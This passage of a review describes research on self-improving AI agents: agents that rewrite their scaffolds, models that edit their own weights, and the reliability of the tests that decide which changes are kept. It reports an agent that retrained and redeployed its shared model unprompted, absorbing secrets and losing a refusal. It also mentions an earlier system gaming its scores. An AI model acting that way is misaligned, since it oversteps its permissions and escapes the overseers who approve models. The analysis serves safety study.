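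A system that can edit its own improver may not do so. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) ran Hyperagents on a task called Combat, with permission to change any of its code. Hyperagents retained 80 modifications, none of which affected the improver. In variants of another system that explicitly allowed the improver to evolve, between 20.5% and 45.2% of the retained modifications changed the improver.

### Hyperagents on new kinds of work

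Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran each method five times, for 100 iterations per run, and reported the median. For paper review, the agent read a machine-learning paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. For robot reward design, it wrote a reward function, the formula that scores a robot's movements during training. The agents practised by writing reward functions to make a simulated four-legged robot walk forward, and were tested on writing one to make it raise its torso as high as possible. The scores below come from held-out tasks.

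| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, improver never changes | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, original prompt | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, prompt rewritten by hand for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 makes the improvement look larger than it was, because the starting agent scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format. An agent that accepted nearly every paper was right 49% of the time, so a more realistic measure of progress is from about 0.5 to 0.710. An AI reviewer that people had designed scored 0.630.

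In the robot task, a reward based only on height scores 0.348, because the robot learns to stand tall and stay there. Hyperagents usually wrote rewards that made it jump, which takes some foresight because the robot has to crouch first.

Changing the improver clearly helped. With the improver held at its first version, the median paper-review score was still zero after 100 iterations, and the full system's advantage was statistically significant on both tasks. Its advantage over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant. On this evidence, Hyperagents can replace the person who rewrites the prompt for each new kind of work, but may not do better than that person. Hyperagents also did no better at coding than the original Darwin Gödel Machine. Its score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 0.084 to 0.267, while the original machine's rose from 0.142 to 0.307.

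### Measuring the improver

To measure improvement at improving, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues introduced improvement@k. It is the gain from a starting agent to the best agent that a given improver produces in k attempts. The improver, M, starts from a task agent, A, and produces up to k new versions, A₁ to Aₖ, each built from A or from one of its descendants. Then

imp@k = score(best of A₁, …, Aₖ) − score(A)

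The improver cannot change during the test, because the result would then mix its initial skill with whatever it learned along the way. The experiments use one set of tasks to pick the best version and a separate set to compute the scores. Suppose a starting agent scores 0.20 and the best of 50 new versions scores 0.45. The improver's imp@50 is the difference, 0.25. A second improver that gets the same starting agent to 0.55 has an imp@50 of 0.35.

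The researchers used this measure to test whether an improver's skill carried over to unfamiliar work. They took one hyperagent from each of the five runs on paper review and robot rewards, choosing the one whose descendants had improved on it most, with gains in later generations counting for less. The new task was to grade solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, with possible marks of 0, 1, 6 and 7. The transferred hyperagents had a median imp@50 of 0.630, compared with 0.0 for both the starting improver and improvers from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine.

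*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) pointed out that the task agent in this test had moved to the new job together with the improver, so either could have caused the gain. The November 2026 version of *Hyperagents* separates the two.

| Transferred part | Median imp@50 | The five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 |
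| Improver only | 0.620 | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from the improver. This is good evidence that a system can get better at making improvements and apply that skill to a different kind of work.

It is harder to say how much skill this amounts to. The starting grader also scored 0.0 because of its output format, so an improver first had to identify the one simple reason every answer was failing. The starting improver made little or no progress in 50 attempts. The transferred improvers had learned to study past results before editing, which may explain most of the difference. This is a real gain in the ability to improve, but from a very low base. When the researchers instead began with a good human-designed grader, a transferred improver raised its score from 0.670 to 0.700 over 200 iterations, and from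 0.561 to 0.601 on the full benchmark.

Two improvers given the same number of attempts can still use different amounts of computing. An evolved hyperagent may call the model more often in each attempt, up to a time limit, so some of its advantage could come from extra computing. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a fair comparison should give both improvers the same starting information and report their gains relative to the computing they use.

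In a further experiment, the researchers let the improvers keep changing for 200 iterations. Hyperagents that began with a transferred agent reached 0.640 on the grading task, and those that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. A crude improver that could rewrite itself had roughly caught up. Starting with a transferred agent apparently saved time, but there is no good evidence that it led to a better grader.

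Other researchers have compared an improver with its own later version more directly. In *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), both started from the same system with the same budget. The original added 4.9 points to the system's average score, and the rewritten one added 7.2. *RSIFlow* (2026) gave several successive improvers the same starting agent and found that the best improver depended on the agent's task. The third version raised the coding score from 48.25 to 67.90, while the two earlier versions barely changed the score or lowered it. On question answering, the third version did slightly worse than either of them.

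### What the system could not change

Hyperagents can rewrite its prompts, tools, memory and order of steps, but several things stayed outside its reach:

- the base model;
- the tasks;
- the evaluation that produced the scores;
- the number of iterations;
- in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents.

Liu and colleagues note that a system that can edit its improver cannot necessarily edit its evaluation or acceptance rules. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept these rules fixed to make runs comparable and to prevent agents from gaming their scores, as the Darwin Gödel Machine had done in a side experiment.

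They also let the system edit its parent-selection rule, which started as purely random choice. In every run, the system soon developed versions of a well-known strategy that balances high scores against options it has rarely tried. The average score over the two tasks was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the human-written rule. With five runs each, none of these differences was statistically significant.

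### How far this is from a system in use

All of these experiments are searches that researchers run before anyone uses the result. The agents worked on benchmark tasks in isolated environments, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues did not deploy the agents they discovered. If a company ran such a search and released the best agent, its customers would receive an ordinary software update rather than a system that extends itself.

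A search can also tolerate failures that would disable a working system. Nearly half of the new agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced could no longer edit code, and it discarded them. A customer-service agent that replaced itself with a broken version would stop working, so it would have to build and test each new version separately while the old one kept serving customers. Testing is also expensive, at about $350 for a single agent's attempt at 60 SWE-bench tasks.

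Real work also gives poorer feedback than the hidden tests that the diagnosis step could read. A customer who gives up may never explain what went wrong. The tasks change as well, so a version that did well on last month's requests might do badly on this month's.

None of these obstacles seems insurmountable. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes AIDE², an agent for AI research that found seven successive improvements to its own code in eight days without human help. Each accepted version made the next round of edits, as it would in a running system, although the tasks still came from a benchmark suite. Zhou and colleagues find that self-evolving coding products already tend to use editable scaffolds. A developer could connect such a product to a loop like AIDE²'s and use records of the product's work as the tests.

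People could probably have followed the Darwin Gödel Machine's changes as they happened, because it produced about six new agents a day, each with a readable record of its code changes. However, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues warn that more capable systems of this type could change much faster than people can audit them.

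## Systems that change their own weights

A hyperagent can rewrite all the code around its base model, but the model stays fixed. Other systems change the model too. Some write their own training data and train on it. Others work out which numbers in the network to alter and overwrite them directly, without training.

### How a weight change differs from a new tool

A stored tool helps only if the agent opens it, and agents often don't. A weight change needs no such step because the network uses its weights to produce all its text. The change can therefore affect every later answer, including answers on subjects unrelated to its purpose. For example, a bad weight change meant to improve work on spreadsheets might affect a conversation about tax law, while a bad note about spreadsheets probably wouldn't.

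Using a lesson takes less computing power when it is stored in the weights than when it is stored in memory. A lesson in memory takes up room in the prompt, and the model has to process it again each time the scaffold retrieves it. A weight change takes computing power once. The new weights replace the old ones, so an answer of a given length takes no more computing power than before.

People can't easily tell what a change to a model's weights will do by reading it. A reviewer can look through a short Python tool and form a fair idea of what it will do, but training can slightly shift millions of unlabeled numbers. Direct edits to the weights are sometimes short enough to fit on one line. One such edit made a model noticeably better at mathematics by adding 0.5 to a single kind of setting in 48 layers of the network. Even with an edit that short, someone has to run the edited model to find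 out how it will answer medical questions or whether it will still refuse dangerous requests.

### What a system needs

An agent that books meeting rooms can store a lesson about date formats in a text file. To put the same lesson into its weights, the agent must be able to read and overwrite them. It also needs either examples to train on or a diagnosis of what in the network causes the failure. Finally, it needs computing power, and training takes more memory than answering because the computer has to store extra numbers for every weight it trains.

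The agent then needs a way to test the new version, preferably on held-out tasks, because most changes to a network's weights make it worse or do nothing. Finally, it needs a way to put the new version into service, usually by saving a new file and having the program that serves the model load it.

### Training on data the model wrote

Developers usually adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. For each example, a program measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. Together, these directions are called the gradient.

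People normally choose the examples used to fine-tune a model. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had the model write them, using a system called SEAL. Given a passage saying that a bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work, the model might write that construction began in about 1924, along with other statements that follow from the passage. The researchers call this text a self-edit, and it can also include training settings. SEAL then fine-tunes the model on the self-edit. The aim is for the model to answer later questions about the bridge without seeing the passage.

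Zweiger and colleagues used reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes rewarded outputs more likely, to teach models to write useful self-edits. They rewarded self-edits according to how well the model performed after the update. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) describes the loop, in which the model writes self-edits, the system applies them, and the results become a new training set for the model, which then writes the next batch. The paper notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program. In SEAL, however, a self-edit can only supply data and settings to an update procedure that people wrote, so the model can't invent a new way of learning.

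SEAL's main failure is catastrophic forgetting. MIT News reports that the model gets worse at earlier tasks as updates accumulate. Every task uses the same weights, so fine-tuning on the bridge passage changes weights that the model also needs for earlier passages, and the error calculation doesn't measure the damage. A system in use would have an extra problem, since it would keep updating indefinitely and a forgotten task might not come up again for weeks. Adam Zweiger told MIT News that fully deployed self-adapting models were "still far off".

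### Attempts to limit forgetting

*Self-Consolidating Language Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes SCoL, a system inspired by SEAL that lets a model choose where in its network to store new information. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which processes the output of the one before. In SCoL, the model reads a passage and lists up to ten layers. The system then attaches small trainable add-ons to those layers and leaves the rest alone. A copy of SEAL wrote the training text in advance, so SCoL learns only where to store it.

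During preparation, the model proposes ten lists for every passage. The system tries each one and scores the result:

r = u − λf

Here u measures how well the updated model has learned the new passage, f measures how much it has lost on earlier ones, and λ sets how heavily to count that loss. In the question-answering experiment, u is accuracy on questions about the new passage, and f is the average drop in accuracy on earlier passages since the model first learned each one. Suppose λ is 1. A list that gives 80% accuracy on the new passage but lowers accuracy on the old ones by an average of 20 points scores 0.60. A list that gives 70% but lowers accuracy on the old ones by 5 points scores 0.65, so the system keeps the second list.

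The winning update stays in place, so a slightly different model chooses the layers for the next passage. After 50 passages, the researchers return to the model they started with and train it to prefer the lists that scored well. They ran two rounds of this process. Wang and colleagues found that SCoL learned more and forgot less than ordinary fine-tuning on one passage after another, and that it beat approaches such as summarising the text. In evaluation, the finished model proposed one list per passage, and the system applied it without trying alternatives. Its protection against forgetting therefore depends on what it learned in training, and no check at that stage would catch a bad update.

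*Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients* (Cho, Chunara and Cha, 2026) describes a method for protecting a model's old behaviour during the training itself. Before an update, the model generates new inputs based on the few old examples that remain and records its own answers to them. The training procedure then scales down any weight changes that conflict with those answers. In tests with five models, the method reduced forgetting more than existing methods did, including on benchmarks not used in training. Within one family of models, it recovered a larger share of what was lost as the models got bigger. Researchers therefore seem able to reduce forgetting, but none of these results shows a model updating itself for months without losing anything.

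A system can also train on feedback from its work instead of on text it wrote. *SIA-W* describes an agent that first improves its scaffold and, once the scaffold has matured, trains its weights on the results of the same tasks. On a LawBench task of classifying criminal charges, the agent scored 16 percentage points higher when it did both than when it changed only its scaffold. This is some evidence that weight changes can improve performance beyond what a better scaffold achieves.

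### Editing the weights directly

In a November 2026 experiment, Fan and colleagues had a model change its own weights without training. They gave the 27-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5, an open model, access to its weights and blocked every tool for calculating gradients. The model had to decide which weights to change and write the code to change them.

In the most fully described session, the model first answered 256 mathematics practice problems, with a limit of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer. It ran out of tokens on 80.5% of them, but 96% of the answers it finished were correct. After receiving these results, the model concluded that its reasoning was sound but too long.

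It could then run Python code that read or replaced weights, answer practice problems with and without its current edit, and inspect its own hidden states. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a layer passes to the next layer for each token. The session allowed 200 runs of code and 20 runs of the network.

The model compared its hidden states for answers it finished and answers that ran out of tokens. The two sets differed most in the late layers, so it made its first edits there. Those edits mostly made its answers worse. In one test, one answer changed from wrong to right and six from right to wrong. The model then wrote that its verbosity might be "established early" and moved its edits to layer 8.

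For its final edit, it averaged the layer-8 hidden states over 20 finished answers and again over 20 unfinished ones. The difference between the two averages is a direction, which it scaled to length one and called u. It then changed the two matrices through which layer 8 produces its output:

W ← W − 0.05uuᵀW

The term uuᵀW is the part of the matrix's output that points along u. The edit removes 5% of this part and leaves the output perpendicular to u unchanged.

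The model tested this edit three times, each time comparing answers with and without it on the same problems and random seeds. In every test, more answers became right than became wrong (4 to 2, 6 to 5 and 14 to 4). The model then submitted the edit. On 490 held-out problems, with eight answers per problem and a higher limit of 16,384 tokens, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

### The eight sessions

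The larger gain, 6.6 points, came from a revised procedure. The model could test up to four edits side by side, and the researchers set aside 300 practice problems that it could not read or use. When the model proposed keeping an edit, the researchers' program tested that edit once on 256 of those problems, and the model then chose whether to submit or withdraw it.

The model submitted an edit in three of the eight sessions. In another three it found no edit worth keeping, and in the remaining two it withdrew an edit after the check on the reserved problems.

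| Session | Edit | Gain in the check | Gain on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds 3.0 to a timing setting in 7 layers | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 2 | Subtracts a measured direction from the last layer's output | 6.6 points | 4.0 points |
| 8 | Adds 0.5 to the same timing setting in 48 layers | 2.5 points | 6.6 points |

The edit from session 1 produced a gain too small to distinguish from zero, yet it scored the same in the check as the edit that turned out best. A check of this size can reject a harmful edit, but it's a poor measure of how good an edit is.

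The steady rise in accuracy over the eight sessions was partly luck. Every session started from the original weights, so each submitted edit replaced the one before. If session 8 had come before session 2, accuracy would have dropped from 63.8% to 61.3% when the weaker edit replaced the stronger one. Three edits of different quality will come in ascending order by chance one time in six.

Both successful edits mainly helped the model finish its answers. With the edit from session 8, the share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%. This 7.5-point drop is slightly larger than the gain in accuracy, which strengthens the suspicion that the edit let the model use ability it already had. Testing the unedited model with a higher token limit, or with an instruction to be brief, would help show whether the edit also added new ability. For a user who has to work within the limit,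 the edited model is still better.

### Repairing a damaged copy

A model may fail to improve itself because no small edit would have helped. Fan and colleagues therefore also created a fault that they knew an edit could fix. In a copy of the 27B model, they overwrote eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with random noise 200 times as strong as the matrix's normal variation, and the copy then solved none of its problems. They had the undamaged model try to repair the copy and told it only that some values were corrupt.

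The model first tried editing the earliest layers, but those edits failed. It then compared the largest weight in each output matrix with that matrix's median. This identified the damaged matrix, where the largest weight was 1,397 times the median, compared with at most about 162 times in any other matrix. The model capped the extreme values in the damaged matrix, but its first cap was too tight, so it settled on a limit of 15 times the median.

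The repaired copy solved 33.0% of 200 held-out problems, compared with 58.5% for the original. Capping only the matrix the model had identified brings the copy to 55.0%, but the model also capped 19 undamaged matrices. The model had worked out the repair using only text, but it also improved performance on images. On six image benchmarks, the damaged copy scored 7.3%, the repaired copy 70.2% and the original 84.3%.

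This is impressive debugging, but the fault was a relatively easy one. Noise 20 or 60 times the normal variation barely affected the model's accuracy, so the researchers had to do damage large enough to be obvious. An undamaged model also did all the reasoning. If a system in use had the same damage to its only copy, it couldn't write the code to repair itself.

### A household agent that edits itself between tasks

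Two days after publishing the mathematics sessions, which never built on one another, the same group reported an agent whose sessions do. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs on the 27B model in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household jobs such as cooling a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The agent works with fixed weights during the "day". At "night" it examines records of practice tasks, looks for a cause of failure in its network, and tests possible edits. It starts the next day and the next night from whatever weights it kept.

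The agent's main fault was writing overlong replies. Each reply was limited to 512 tokens, and in nearly half of them the agent reached the limit before naming an action, which wasted the step. Part of the cut-off reply then appeared in the next prompt as the agent's last action, which made another overlong reply more likely. After six wasted steps in a row, the chance of wasting the next was 80%.

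On the first night, the agent found no useful edit. On the second, it tried the wrong layer, then the right change with the wrong sign, and finally an edit to one matrix in layer 16 that reduced the waste. That second night took 7.7 hours on the same graphics processor that runs the agent. Over thousands of held-out attempts, the edited agent completed 45.2% of tasks, compared with 41.6% for an unedited copy. The gain was similar in rooms where it had never practised. When both agents attempted the same task with the same random seed, only the edited agent succeeded in 15.5% of pairs, and only the unedited copy succeeded in 11.9%.

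On the third and fourth nights, the agent started from the already edited weights but found no further improvement, so it withdrew the new edits and kept only the one earlier improvement.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to runtime self-extension through weights, but it differs from real work in important ways. The simulator reports whether each task succeeded, and the agent studies practice tasks it runs for that purpose, not records of jobs for a user. An engineer might also have achieved much of the same gain by raising the 512-token limit.

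A model can add parts to its network as well as change its existing weights. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote a small program that reads the model's hidden states, and installed it as an extra layer. The model's accuracy on problems from two 2026 mathematics competitions rose from 64% to 71%.

### Why smaller models failed

Fan and colleagues gave the same mathematics task to Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights. The 2B model never made an edit. Nine in ten of its code runs failed, and it described itself as having no "actual neural network weights" to change. The 4B model guessed at edits, such as adding random noise to its weights. The edited version solved nothing in any of 17 tests, but the model kept adding edits until it withdrew them all at the end. The 9B model reduced its own accuracy to zero. It had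 tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests couldn't show whether an edit made it fail problems it could previously solve.

None of the three models could repair a damaged copy of itself either. The 9B model printed a figure showing that the damaged matrix was about eight times as variable as any other, but its output included no comment on the difference.

The 27B model stood out mostly for its experimental method. It took measurements before editing and dropped edits that did badly in tests. This suggests that larger models could be better still at editing themselves, but the evidence for a trend is thin. It comes from one family of models, and each smaller model had only one complete session on its own weights, while the 27B model had at least ten. The 27B model also withdrew its edit in the one session it ran under the same token limit as the others. The household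 experiment does support the pattern, since there too only the 27B agent found an edit that held up.

### Irregular's experiment

In all these experiments, researchers asked the model to improve itself or built the procedure that made it do so. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company Irregular, describes an agent that retrained its own model although nobody had mentioned training.

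The system used one open-weights model, which anyone can download, to run both an application and the coding agent that maintained it. The application translated plain requests into a query language called kelp. Irregular had invented kelp, so the model had never seen it, and the application got 0% of its held-out test queries right. The agent was told that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked to make the system handle those queries correctly. It had access to the application's code, the model's weights, training tools and tests, and it could put a new model into service.

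The agent traced the errors to the shared model, fine-tuned it and replaced the original with the new version, which then served the application's users and every future copy of the coding agent.

Irregular found that agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had training tools and access to the weights, and less likely when there was a clear way to fix the application's own code. The model's ability also mattered. Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the files suggested it. They were less reliable at completing the full update, which is harder than proposing one because it requires preparing data, training without errors and getting the services to load the result.

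The update could change more than the model's knowledge of kelp. In one demonstration, the retrained model absorbed sensitive information and later reproduced it without access to the original source, so deleting the source would not have removed the information. Someone can delete a secret from an agent's memory file, but the dependable way to remove one from the weights is to go back to an older version, which also discards the repair. Self-training can also weaken safety behaviour. In another demonstration, retraining removed a refusal that the model had learned. Both effects reached every service and agent that used the shared model.

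The agent's task is enough to explain why it changed itself. It had a broken application to fix, and fine-tuning is a normal way to teach a model an unfamiliar language. This makes the result more relevant to ordinary companies, because an agent would need only a broad instruction and broad permissions to do the same. But Irregular gave the agent access to everything it needed and chose a problem well suited to training. The experiment shows that an agent can do this unprompted, but it provides little evidence of how often agents do so in practice.

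Irregular advises controlling whether an agent's task includes changing the model at all, and who evaluates and approves the new version. Permission to train and permission to deploy may each be reasonable for a coding agent, but together they let it replace the model that everyone else depends on.

### Which deployed systems could do this

Most commercial agents could not change their own weights, because their scaffolds only exchange text with a model whose weights stay on the developer's servers. A customer's coding agent built on Claude or GPT can rewrite its own tools and instructions, but not the model's weights. A possible exception is an agent that holds the customer's login details for a provider that sells fine-tuning as a service. The agent could order a retrained version of its model and switch to it without seeing the weights.

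Systems are more exposed when an organisation runs an open-weights model on its own machines. Irregular observes that more organisations are doing this to save money, protect their data and keep control of their systems. For an agent to change its own weights, its account must also have permission to overwrite them, and there must be a way for the new version to go into service. A company can block both steps by storing the weights as read-only files and requiring a person to approve each new model.

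Limited computing power may not be much of a barrier. Direct editing needs only enough to run the model, which any machine serving it already has, and the household agent made its edit on one graphics processor. Lack of skill is the bigger barrier for now, since the 27B model submitted nothing in most of its sessions.

AI developers hold the weights of the most capable models and already use agents to write code and run training experiments. Whether one of those agents could retrain the model it runs on depends on internal permissions that outsiders cannot normally see.

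## How the system decides which changes to keep

An acceptance test decides whether a system keeps a change. Many of the changes these systems propose make them worse, so the quality of this test limits what the rest of the loop can achieve. The 9-billion-weight model that cut its own accuracy to zero had a poor acceptance test.

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured how often that happens. They had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for jobs such as classifying questions and solving school math problems. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instruction. The researchers also scored every version on 600 held-out tasks. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites helped, depending on the setup,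 and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 percentage points.

### Why a poor test makes a system drift

Suppose every change a system proposes would lower its accuracy by one point. A perfect test would lead the system to reject them all, but with a noisy test on fresh tasks each round, some changes look like improvements by luck. If that happens in one round out of five, the system loses about 20 points over 100 rounds while recording 20 improvements in its log. Hu and Tang derive the general rule that the expected loss per round is the harm a change does multiplied by the chance that a harmful change passes.

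*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* describes an experiment in which models rewrote their scaffolds for 89 command-line tasks without any tests, relying on their own reading of earlier attempts. GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. The average over three models fell by less than a point, so a poor signal doesn't always noticeably lower performance, but it produced no overall gain in this experiment.

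### What each signal misses

| Signal | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Whether code gives the expected output for chosen inputs | Anything the tests don't cover, and mistakes in the tests |
| Simulator | Whether the task succeeds in an artificial setting | Differences between that setting and real work |
| User feedback | Whether a person accepted or liked the result | Errors the person didn't notice |
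| Judging model | Whether another model thinks the answer is right | Errors that look right to a model |
| Agreement between answers | Whether separate attempts match | Mistakes that all the attempts share |

Unit tests are the most common signal for code. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programs to write, from a reader for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature separately, but hidden tests combined the features as a real user would. One agent's database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't use columns that came from joining two tables. Adding visible tests of combined features shrank the gap between visible and hidden scores from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but widened it by 25 points on a C compiler.

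Tests can also be wrong. A manual check of 20 randomly chosen test environments in *ProbeAgent* (2026) found that six had either a wrong expected value or an ambiguous output format. Some required exact spacing that was not specified in the instructions. A system that follows the instructions can therefore fail, and adapting to the test's quirks improves its score.

Simulators and games help a great deal because they give richer feedback, often after every move. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it could only revise its play, and 77.5 when it could also write itself notes, skills and tools. However, the agent adapted to each game separately and was scored on that same game. A booking agent that practised on simulated customers would have the further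 problem of learning nothing about the kinds of customer the simulator's designers forgot.

User feedback comes from real work, but it is often late or missing. A developer who merges Copilot's code may not find a bug in it until months later, and by then the system may have stored the approach as a success.

A judging model can assess work that has no fixed answer, such as an essay, but it may repeat its own mistakes if it also wrote the work. Comparing independent attempts can catch these mistakes only when they differ between attempts. In *FCP* (2026), separate "formalizers" turned written requirements into exact conditions for a program to meet. In three tasks they agreed with one another but were wrong, each time because of an ambiguous phrase. In one of these, which was to save a file safely, a planted bug made the computer write the file to disk before the program had handed over all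 its data. A crash could then lose data, but the program still passed every test and met every requirement.

### When checking is easier than producing

A system can try many answers, most of them bad, and reliably keep a good one when answers are easy to verify. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check the answer, 83 and 97, in seconds. A completed sudoku is also quick to check, as is a mathematical proof in a form that a computer can verify.

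Automatic checking works when a quick check covers everything that matters about the answer. It works less well for a compiler, because checking its output on one program is easy but nobody can run it on every possible program. Checking legal advice may take as much expertise as writing it, and the results of a business plan may take years to arrive. In such cases, a self-improving system can use something easier to measure, such as whether the customer seemed satisfied, and risk improving only that. Or it can wait for a person to check, and improve no faster than people can review its changes.

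Checking a change to a system is also harder than checking one answer, because the change affects all the system's later tasks. An agent can write a one-line lesson about dates in a second, but someone has to run the agent on many tasks, with and without the lesson, to find out whether it does more good than harm.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* compares choosing among several attempts at a task with rewriting the scaffold. When models made five attempts at each command-line task and chose the best by their own judgement, their average success rate rose from 68.2% to 72.3%. When they used their judgement to rewrite their scaffolds over five rounds, it fell to 67.4%. With real tests, choosing among five attempts raised the average from 67.6% to 82.0%, while rewriting the scaffold raised the success rate of a single attempt to only 69.7%. The models were apparently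 good enough at recognising a better answer, but not at working out which general change would produce one.

### How luck looks like improvement

Even an honest, well-designed test can mislead a system that tries many changes. Suppose a system makes 80 variants of itself and tests each on 50 tasks, about the scale of the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot search. Suppose also that none of the changes had any effect, so every variant has a true accuracy of 0.30. The standard error, which is the typical size of the luck in one variant's score, is

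√(0.30 × 0.70 / 50) ≈ 0.065

About two-thirds of the variants will score between 0.24 and 0.36. But the system keeps the highest scorer, and the highest of 80 independent results lies on average about 2.43 standard errors above the true value:

2.43 × 0.065 ≈ 0.16

If 80 equally good variants with a true success rate of 30% are each tested on 50 tasks, the top scorer appears to solve about 46%. Using 500 tasks shrinks this overestimate from 16 percentage points to 5. Testing only eight variants on 50 tasks shrinks it less, to 9 points.

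Real searches are usually less extreme. The variants share code and face the same tasks, so part of their luck is shared, and that part gives no variant an advantage over the others. Some variants are also truly better. In the Polyglot search by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, the best agent kept roughly two-thirds of its apparent gain on the full benchmark.

Hu and Tang found that scores overstated accuracy more when the test was smaller. When a loop reused the same 16 tasks in every round, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on held-out tasks. With 256 tasks, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

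A lucky winner can also block real progress. If the variant that scored 0.46 becomes the version to beat, a later variant with a true accuracy of 0.38 will usually score lower, and the system will discard it. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Their results are consistent with lock-in, though they did not isolate it as the cause.

Hu and Tang tested several rules that require stronger evidence before accepting a change, including one that picks a winner on half the tasks and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half. Over whole runs, none of them beat simply keeping the highest scorer. A strict rule keeps out changes that scored well by luck, but it also rejects small, real improvements. Larger tests led to better final instructions for classifying questions, but not for mathematics.

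### What held-out tasks fix

The winner's luck does not carry over to tasks that were not used to choose it. If the variant that scored 0.46 attempts 50 new tasks, its expected score is 0.30. One retest could easily give 0.24 or 0.36, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused tasks removed the average overstatement, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. This works only if nobody uses the new tasks to choose a version. If a developer tries 80 systems and publishes the one with the best held-out score, that score again tends to be too high.

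*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* also applied this test to self-written scaffolds. The models improved their scaffolds on 45 tasks, used 10 more to pick a version, and then attempted 34 new ones. One model gained 1.2 points, one stayed the same and one lost 1.4, so the change averaged about zero. With only 34 tasks, the test could have missed a real gain of a few points, but probably not a large one.

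Held-out tasks from the same benchmark also have a weakness, because they share its peculiarities. *Harness-Delta Attribution* describes a case in which a stronger model wrote its knowledge of ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks, into a weaker model's scaffolds. The scaffolds seemed to transfer very well, with gains on the held-out tasks close to those on the practice tasks, but that knowledge would be of little use outside the benchmark. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which the agent practises on tasks from five benchmarks and researchers also test it on five others that it did not use in its first stage of practice.

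A system in use would have to set aside some of its own work as test tasks. It would also need the correct answers to those tasks, which seldom come with ordinary work.

### An agent that extends its own query language

*A Self-Improving Agent that Grows its Own DSL* (Chuang, Ge and colleagues at PayPal, October 2026) describes a system that needs no answer key. Its agent answers questions about a shop's transactions, such as how much the top buyer spent. The agent writes each answer as an expression in a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language for one kind of job, and an ordinary program calculates the result.

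In one experiment, the language started with nine operators, such as sum, mean and maximum. They could add up all the shop's sales but not each buyer's purchases. The agent's model invents questions that a shop owner might ask and counts how often it would need each missing operator to answer them. It then writes a new operator, such as per_group_sum, which takes a list of buyers and a list of amounts and returns each buyer's total.

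The agent keeps the operator only if it passes these checks:

1. **Agreement.** The model writes the operator a second time in a different style. Both versions must give the same results on the records of 63 invented shops and on awkward inputs, such as empty lists and missing names.
2. **Conservation.** The operator must obey a law that connects it to operators the agent already trusts. Here, the buyers' totals must add up to the shop's total sales.
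3. **Use.** When the agent uses the operator to answer a new question, a second expression written from the question alone must give the same result.

Suppose Ana spends $20, Ben spends $35 and Ana spends another $10. The correct totals are $30 for Ana and $35 for Ben, which add up to $65, the same as the three sales. A faulty operator that keeps only each buyer's latest purchase would return $10 and $35. These add up to $45, so the agent would reject the operator without being told the correct totals.

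After two rounds of adding operators, the agent could answer 336 types of question, up from 10. To test the checks, Chuang and colleagues made 138 faulty variants of 14 accepted operators, for instance by swapping a plus for a minus.

| Acceptance rule | Faulty variants accepted (of 138) | Correct operators rejected (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept anything that runs | 129 | 0 |
| Agreement only | 0 | 0 |
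| Conservation only | 10 | 1 |
| Agreement and conservation | 0 | 1 |
| Agreement and conservation, same bug in both versions | 10 | 1 |
| A model judges whether the operator is correct | 0 | 2 |

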